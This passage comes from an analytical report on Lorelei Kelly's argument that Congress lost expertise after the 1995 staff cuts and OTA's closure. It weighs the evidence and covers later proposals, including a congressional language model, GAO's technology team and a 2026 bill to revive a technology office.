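Kelly's argument depends on the claim that offices with fewer or less experienced aides take more of their policy from lobbyists, which neither the head counts nor these surveys measure. To test it, a researcher would have to compare how closely the bills and votes of well-staffed and thinly staffed offices follow lobbyists' proposals. The researcher would also have to separate offices that need a lobbyist's help from those that simply agree with the lobbyist, which are easy to confuse, as the Citigroup bill shows.

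There is better evidence on whether expertise helps members pass laws. The political scientists Craig Volden and Alan Wiseman sorted every bill introduced from 1973 to 2016 into 19 subjects and scored each member on how far their bills got and how much those bills would have changed. They report in Good Authority's *Members of Congress are specializing less often. That makes them less effective* (2020) that specialists did better than generalists, even after accounting for advantages such as chairing a committee. The most effective House members devoted about 60 percent of their bills to one subject. Yet by 2020 only about 20 percent of House members devoted at least half of their bills to one subject, and specialists had become rarer since the mid-1990s.

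This supports Kelly's view that Congress has lost expertise and that the loss matters. But the expertise here is the members' own, and Volden and Wiseman think specializing is in large part a member's choice. Also, their score measures whether a member's bills advance, so a bill that a lobbyist wrote would count as much as one that a committee's staff wrote.

### Whether Congress used its experts

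Betsy Wright Hawkings disputes how much OTA helped Congress. Hawkings worked on Capitol Hill for 25 years, seven of them before OTA closed, mostly as a chief of staff. Hawkings later ran the governance program at Democracy Fund, which paid for Goldschmidt's first survey. In Cato Unbound's *Congressional Tech Knowledge Must Start at Home*, part of a 2019 exchange on reviving OTA, Hawkings wrote that ordinary members mostly "did not know it was there, much less what it did". Hawkings also argued that Congress was no more literate in technology then, citing the House's old internal computer network, which had no internet access or outside email.

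The computer network is a poor example, because OTA had no responsibility for the House's computers. Hawkings knows this and thinks it proves the point, because members needed help with their own technology and OTA didn't give it. But members who struggle with email still need to know whether a missile shield would work.

Hawkings's observation about ordinary members is harder to dismiss, and it comes from someone who agrees that Congress is badly short of resources. It also fits Kelly's own account of knowledge being concentrated in the committees. OTA normally took requests from committee chairs, so most members could not request its help directly.

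Erica Goldman supports rebuilding OTA but writes in *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) that it "ultimately closed because of a lack of demand". Goldman argues that advice has to be credible, legitimate and relevant to what its audience is deciding, and that OTA's met only the first two conditions. OTA took most of a decade to become credible and legitimate. By 1977 its first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and board members had their own aides working inside the office. The board then stepped back from hiring, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw its paper on missile defense.

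Lack of demand can't be the whole explanation for OTA's closure, because Republicans also wanted budget cuts and some conservatives distrusted its work. But it does explain why so few members fought to save the office. It is also a problem for Kelly, who mostly describes a shortage in the supply of expertise. Senior aides told Goldschmidt that nonpartisan expertise was very important, but saying so in a survey required them to give up nothing. An office shows real demand when it gives up something to get that expertise, such as an aide's time or a press secretary's salary.

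Members' spending choices suggest that many offices want publicity more than expertise. Glastris and Edwards cite an estimate by the Congressional Management Foundation that members had moved roughly a third of their staff capacity from policymaking to communications in about a decade. In Cato Unbound's *Congress Shifted to Advocacy. Can It Shift Back?*, Will Rinehart argues that round-the-clock news and social media have turned congressional offices outward, so a revived OTA would make only a marginal difference. This is a good argument against simply giving each member more money for staff, but a weaker one against shared staff, because a single member can't reassign a committee's engineer to communications.

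Rinehart also thinks that journalists exaggerate how little members know. After the 2018 hearings with Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Sundar Pichai of Google, reporters mocked the confused questions. Rinehart admits there were some but points to better ones, such as when Senator Lindsey Graham asked Zuckerberg where an unhappy Facebook user could go instead. At Pichai's hearing, several Republicans, including SOPA's sponsor Lamar Smith, argued that Google's results were biased against conservatives. Critics took this for ignorance, but Rinehart suggests that politicians naturally care how they look in search results.

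Televised hearings are a bad test of what members know, since members use them to perform for voters. Kelly's case rests on interviews about everyday work, not hearings. Rinehart also comes close to Kelly's view, and blames a shortage of technical understanding on certain powerful committees that don't specialize in technology.

Patashnik, writing with Justin Peck in 2014, adds two points to the complaint that critics expect Congress to behave like a research institute. First, some of Congress's hundreds of members know a subject well, so a general claim about what "Congress" understands can mislead. Second, Congress shares the work of solving problems with the president and the courts, so critics shouldn't expect it to solve them alone. Kelly could accept both points and still ask why members get so little help with their share of the work.

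Patashnik and Peck mention a more serious problem for Kelly's argument. Studies of how Congress uses policy analysis have consistently found that reports have little independent effect on what legislators decide. One of those studies came out in 1995, so it describes Congress before the cuts. If reports seldom changed members' minds even then, losing the reports would have changed few votes. Analysis can still help in other ways, such as by warning members about a bill's likely effects before those effects embarrass them.

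### Polarization, fundraising and party leaders

Kelly has never blamed staff cuts alone, and in the article with Goldschmidt also blames parties that treat committee seats as "campaign currency" and give the best ones to members who raise the most money. Glastris and Edwards report that both parties had told members to spend four hours a day phoning donors, plus another hour or two at fundraising events. Members spent three to four hours on everything else, from hearings and votes to meeting constituents. Hiring more experts would not give members that time back, and the aides in Goldschmidt's survey were unhappiest about lack of time.

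Gingrich cut staff and increased party leaders' control at the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. From 1995, House leaders chose committee chairs, and Republicans limited chairs to six years. Ralph Regula, an Ohio Republican, had become the House's leading expert on public lands over 26 years on an appropriations subcommittee. The House lost the use of his knowledge because the term limit ended his chairmanship in 2001, not because it had cut staff.

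The Senate cut its committee staff by about 16 percent in 1995, roughly half the House's percentage cut. Glastris and Edwards report that hearings then fell by nearly 50 percent in the House and by a quarter in the Senate, which gives a little support to the view that staff cuts were to blame. But hearings rose again when Democrats ran Congress from 2007 to 2010, even though House committees had only 10 percent more staff in 2010 than in 2006. The majority's priorities seem to have mattered at least as much as the number of staff.

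Other evidence fits the staffing explanation poorly. The Senate had kept more of its committee staff than the House, yet it bypassed its committees more often. In 2013 and 2014, more than half of the major bills that reached the Senate floor had skipped committee, compared with about 40 percent in the House, according to figures Goldschmidt takes from the political scientist Barbara Sinclair. Experts have little influence on a bill that party leaders write and bring straight to the floor.

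Polarization may be both a cause and a result of Congress's loss of expertise. In the 2022 survey, 66 percent of Democratic aides and 54 percent of Republican aides strongly agreed that otherwise uncontroversial ideas had failed because of polarization. Kelly would say that shared staff used to build the relationships that kept such ideas alive. But Glastris and Edwards, who are sympathetic to Kelly, write that cooperation between the parties was already weakening in the late 1980s, when OTA and the LSOs still existed.

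## From lost experts to data and AI

In 2012 Kelly mainly wanted Congress to rebuild its expert staff. By 2019 Kelly was mainly asking for better systems: shared data, secure communications and more reliable ways to collect what constituents know. This was mostly a change of emphasis, since Kelly's 2011 HuffPost post had already proposed using technology to connect members with local experts.

At a panel in April 2016, Kelly argued for more technologists and more staff generally, and said that the 1995 cuts had empowered lobbyists, according to New America's *Does Congress Need More Nerds?* (2016). Some of the other panelists doubted that members could spend more on their own staff without hurting themselves politically. Kelly then suggested ways around the problem, such as letting witnesses testify by video, taking edits to bills from the public and holding committee-run hackathons. New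 America's account includes the objection that people can be good at using technology and still not understand the policy questions it raises, and this objection also applies to much of Kelly's later work.

### Kelly's proposals from 2019 to 2025

In January 2019 the House created a Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. It passed 202 recommendations in four years, and a permanent subcommittee then took over the work. Kelly supported the select committee as part of a group of outside organizations nicknamed the "Fix Congress" cohort.

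That year, in *Modernizing Congress*, Kelly (2019) repeated the 2012 diagnosis that Congress had lost its experts and depended on party leaders. Kelly also described a new advantage for lobbyists. Companies repackage the free data that Congress publishes about lawmaking and sell it at prices that many members' offices can't afford. Kelly concluded that Congress most needed a digital infrastructure for the whole institution and common standards for collecting data, whereas Kelly had earlier put staff first.

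Kelly had started the project looking for ways to crowdsource policy ideas and interviewed 18 aides in the district offices of three House members. Each office had its own methods. Rick Crawford, an Arkansas Republican, had deleted his Facebook account, given constituents his cellphone number and set up local advisory councils to match his committee assignments. These councils resembled the expert groups Kelly had proposed in 2011. Kelly decided that no single method would suit every district, but that shared systems would help them all.

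One of the three offices fits the 2012 argument better than the 2019 one. Aides to Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, generally saw no urgent need for new technology because they had decades of experience between them. They said that without that experience, they would want a platform to remind them what Cooper had said on an issue and which bills he had supported. Experienced staff can evidently do some of what Kelly wants systems to do, though few offices keep their aides that long.

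Kelly's 2019 report also includes "lived experience" in its definition of expertise. A veteran who has waited a year for benefits knows something about the system that an analyst may miss, but doesn't necessarily know which reform would shorten the wait. Under this definition, Congress could become better informed by hearing from more constituents, even if nobody compared the possible reforms for it.

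Kelly proposes a "trust engine" to sort and filter the information that reaches members, and compares it to Amazon's product recommendations. A committee aide Kelly interviewed instead wanted a trustworthy version of Wikipedia written by subject experts. The trust engine would help aides find good material, but the expert-written Wikipedia would also require Congress to pay people to produce it.

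Kelly's two later statements to appropriators don't mention 1995 or OTA. In *Testimony of Lorelei Kelly* (March 2020), Kelly asked a House subcommittee for money to help members' offices try research-backed ways of consulting constituents. Kelly also wanted more full-time employees for the offices that run the House's computer systems, and a secure emergency network like FirstNet, which serves executive agencies. Kelly warned that the coronavirus might strand members across the country, and the pandemic soon led Congress to hold hearings online.

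The House testimony repeats two concerns from 2012, the flood of unsorted information and Congress's dependence on outsiders. This time the outsiders that worry Kelly are technology companies, whose "whims and offerings" Kelly says Congress should not have to accept. As a better model, Kelly described an environmental justice bill that communities affected by pollution had mostly written themselves on an online editing platform, with help from House committee staff. The public could see who was contributing, which is an improvement on a lobbyist's private memo. But those communities, like lobbyists, had a stake in the outcome, and Congress would still need someone to judge whether their bill would work.

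In *Testimony Concerning the Establishment of a Senate Modernization Task Force*, for fiscal year 2024, Kelly asked the Senate to create its own body to work on modernization, starting with a plan for keeping Congress running in an emergency. Kelly also wanted committees to keep hearing witnesses by video so that small-business owners and poorly funded nonprofits could testify. The 2012 paper contained a similar complaint about who gets heard.

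The March 2024 article *Digitizing Democracy* (Kelly, 2024) stays closest to the original argument. Kelly wrote that Congress had eliminated its "deep pools of common knowledge" and that lobbyists supplied plenty of specialized information. Kelly proposed that universities train congressional staff, now that House offices could pay for professional certificates. All the aides Kelly interviewed about this in 2023 talked about needing AI to save time. Universities already do some of this training. In August 2026, for example, Stanford held a three-day course for congressional staff, the *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence*.

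Training could make existing aides better at questioning what lobbyists tell them. But it would not create the shared staff whose loss Kelly described, and lobbying firms could still hire the trained aides.

After the 2024 election, in a guest post called *Modernization in Congress*, Kelly predicted that Republican leaders would be less willing to increase Congress's capacity, and that reformers would probably concentrate on efficiency and projects already under way. This may help explain why Kelly was asking for systems more often than for staff. But the same post also gives a reason to want more experts. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to federal agencies' readings of unclear laws, and Kelly argued that Congress therefore had to write clearer ones.

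Kelly's emphasis had moved furthest from lost experts by January 2025, in an article for The Conversation that Gizmodo republished as *The Communications Tech Used by Congress Is Absurdly Out of Date*. Kelly didn't mention OTA, the 1995 changes or lobbyists, and wrote instead that members "can't hear the American people, or even each other". District offices had got secure Wi-Fi only in 2023, and some meetings had ended after 40 minutes because staff were using the free version of Zoom. Kelly called for more investment and for "deliberative technology", websites where people post ideas and respond to each other while AI summarizes the discussion.

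These examples show that Congress had poor equipment, but not that the equipment explains its poor decisions. Better communications would help both constituents and lobbyists reach an aide, who would still have to decide whom to believe.

In this work Kelly treats AI mainly as a tool for Congress. The main exception is the Senate testimony, where Kelly calls generative AI, synthetic media and machine learning an "emergent threat" to democracy when companies and influence campaigns use them, and proposes making reliable public information easier to find. The guest post lists AI among the subjects members should study. Kelly doesn't say in either piece how Congress should regulate AI developers or whether advanced AI could escape human control.

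### The First Branch LLM

*Could Congress Leverage AI to Help Restore Faith in US Democracy?* (September 2024) outlines Kelly's most ambitious proposal, a "First Branch LLM". This would be a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, built on Congress's own records. "First Branch" refers to Congress's place in Article I of the Constitution.

Three kinds of material would go into it:

- anonymized casework, the records of constituents who asked a member for help with veterans' benefits, Social Security or federal grants
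- congressional archives, including the Library of Congress and the federal depository libraries, which keep government documents for the public in every state
- constituent testimony from public meetings and online discussions that members hold, with checks that the participants are genuine

Each member now manages casework data separately, so 441 offices could see the same failure in a federal program without realizing it was widespread. Under Kelly's plan, the offices would share what they learned. Members would also get a searchable record of what constituents had told Congress, similar to the Congressional Record of what members say. Kelly hopes this would give members feedback between elections and make them pay attention to people other than voters and donors. It would also give courts a fuller record for interpreting laws.

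Kelly says the system would need publicly maintained data storage and an architecture that connects records held in many places. Kelly calls the system achievable but "costly to implement", and gives no cost estimate. For comparison, Kelly mentions Congress's $10 million innovation fund, which was already understaffed for its existing work. Kelly calls the article a conceptual plan and describes the data in much more detail than the model.

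Kelly does not test the proposal against the 2012 distinction between information and knowledge, so the following assessment is this report's, not Kelly's. A good test is Kelly's list of what a member needs to know before supporting a colleague's bill. A language model with well-organized records could find earlier versions of the bill, explain what had changed, look for a similar Senate bill and summarize related casework. This would be more than sorting, because current models can compare documents and put them in context, which is much of what Kelly meant by knowledge. Personal offices would probably benefit most because they have the least expert help.

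The model would have more trouble estimating what a bill would do. Casework shows where existing programs fail, but it contains little information about a technology that few constituents have used. Congress could not have learned from constituents' letters in 1984 whether a missile shield would work. Kelly wants the system to include scientific and other expertise produced for Congress, and good technical studies could make the model useful here too. But the system would depend for those studies on the same support agencies that Kelly said had too few experts.

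The constituent data also needs careful handling because people who ask for help or attend a meeting are not a representative sample of their district, and an organized group could send its members to many meetings. Kelly's authentication checks could show that participants are real people, but not that their views are typical. Ohio State University's online town halls, which Kelly praised in the 2020 testimony, handle this problem better because they start with a representative sample of constituents.

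Members would also have to trust the model's answers. OTA had a bipartisan board, outside reviewers and analysts whom members could question in person. Kelly doesn't say who would check the answers, or what would happen if one party thought the model's summaries were biased. A model can draft a fair account of the trade-offs, but that won't settle much unless both parties accept it as fair. A model also wouldn't rebuild the relationships across party lines that Kelly says the shared staff created. It makes more sense as a tool for expert staff than as a replacement for them.

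### Technology advice in Congress today

Congress has meanwhile rebuilt some of its human expertise. A 2023 article in Washington Monthly traces this to the 2018 hearings with Facebook and Google, which embarrassed members into looking for better advice. In January 2019, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) after a Senate report called for it.

House Democrats still wanted a separate office, and in May 2019 they proposed $6 million to revive OTA, according to *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* (Cahlink, 2019). *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (CSRL, 2026) reports that the Senate later removed the money. Some Republicans still resented OTA's work on missile defense, and Bill Posey of Florida accused it of revealing sensitive information. In October 2019, a report that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy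 of Public Administration recommended investing in GAO, and Congress then funded STAA in full. Zach Graves, a policy analyst who had advised on the question, told Washington Monthly that Congress "chose the path of least resistance".

GAO (2022) reported that STAA grew from 49 people in fiscal 2019 to 129 in July 2022, including 32 with doctorates. By 2023 it had 150, about as many as OTA had near the end of its existence. GAO reported in March 2025 that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. The explainers are short enough for a member to take onto the House floor, so they meet a need that OTA's long studies did not.

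For the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidized American semiconductor manufacturing, STAA's experts compiled more than 70 policy options and briefed committees. The final law matched many of those options, but the team's director told Washington Monthly that STAA's influence had probably been limited. The work came late in the drafting, and the published report mostly collected options from other sources and from experts it did not name.

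The team has had a clearer effect when it checks government programs. In 2021 it warned that a planned Department of Homeland Security system for detecting biological attacks could produce even more false alarms than the system it would replace. The department withdrew the project. This is close to GAO's usual auditing work, and Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, worries that STAA does too much of it and too little long-range analysis. Unlike OTA, STAA has no board of legislators and doesn't make the outside experts it consults co-authors.

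STAA's funding depends on GAO's. In 2025 a House plan would have cut GAO's budget by $396.5 million, and GAO officials warned that its technology assessment work could disappear, according to CSRL's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress does not seem to have made a cut on that scale. GAO requested $860 million for fiscal 2027, which it described as 5.9 percent more than it received for 2026. That implies it received about $812 million for 2026. Even with the requested amount, GAO would have 10.2 percent fewer staff than at the end of fiscal 2024. These figures cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many people STAA has lost, if any.

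Fellowships also provide expertise. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes three: TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies, and the Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff in AI policy. Fellows work inside the office, as Kelly's shared staff did, and can explain a technical proposal on the day an aide needs it.

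Critics cited in Transformer worry about who pays for such fellowship programs, which they say too often have links to the technology industry. The companies have a lot at stake, and in 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million between them. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thinks privately funded fellowships do more good than harm, but asks why Congress doesn't hire the people itself. A fellow's funding does not prove bias, but the arrangement resembles the "outsourced policy" that a former aide described to Kelly in 2012, in which an outside organization decides what kind of help Congress gets.

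### The 2026 bill for a new technology office

On October 29, 2026, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced H.R. 10946 to revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. His co-sponsors were Democrats Don Beyer, Sean Casten and Bill Foster, and one Republican, Jay Obernolte of California. Casten said he felt able to judge energy technologies but not cybersecurity or gene drives, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026).

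The sponsors' main new argument concerns AI. Lobbyists for AI companies are offering members draft bills, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026). One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. A busy office may have no one who can judge whether those thresholds are sensible, which is the danger Kelly described in 2012. The federation supports the sponsors' bill and supplies members with its own policy proposals, so it too has an interest in the debate.

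Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks. It could take on scientists and engineers for up to a year while they were on leave from universities, industry or research groups, and it would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid repeating their work. It would also write longer assessments, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

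A two-week deadline would greatly improve on the 18 to 24 months that an OTA study took, but it may still be too slow for some offices. At New America's 2016 panel, people who had worked in Congress said that aides often had only three to five days to learn an issue, so they called lobbyists. The one-year posts would bring in people with current technical knowledge, but they would leave just as they had learned how Congress works. An engineer on leave from an AI company would also be advising on rules that could affect that company.

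The bill specifies no funding. According to Will, the most recent request was for $6 million. OTA's last budget would be about $45 million in today's money, and Graves told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. With $6 million, the office could answer some urgent questions but could hardly also produce long studies like OTA's.

Earlier versions of the bill stalled in committee. The 2019 bill, which had 51 Democratic sponsors and one Republican, died there, according to LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). A 2022 version did too (LegiScan, 2022), and LegiScan (2023) lists no action on the next one after its referral. When Will reported on the new bill on November 2, Congress had about two months left to pass it. If it doesn't pass by early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

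If Congress passed the bill and funded it properly, it would restore a source of technical advice that serves both chambers and has no product to sell. The new office could also reach the ordinary members whom OTA rarely served, but it would need a rule like the one in the 2019 version of the bill. That version would have let any member request an assessment, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*.

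But the bill covers only science and technology. It would not replace the committee specialists the House has lost, help aides stay in their jobs longer, or reduce party leaders' control over what reaches the floor. It would also leave in place the ban on caucuses pooling money to hire staff. The House could lift that ban by changing its own rules.
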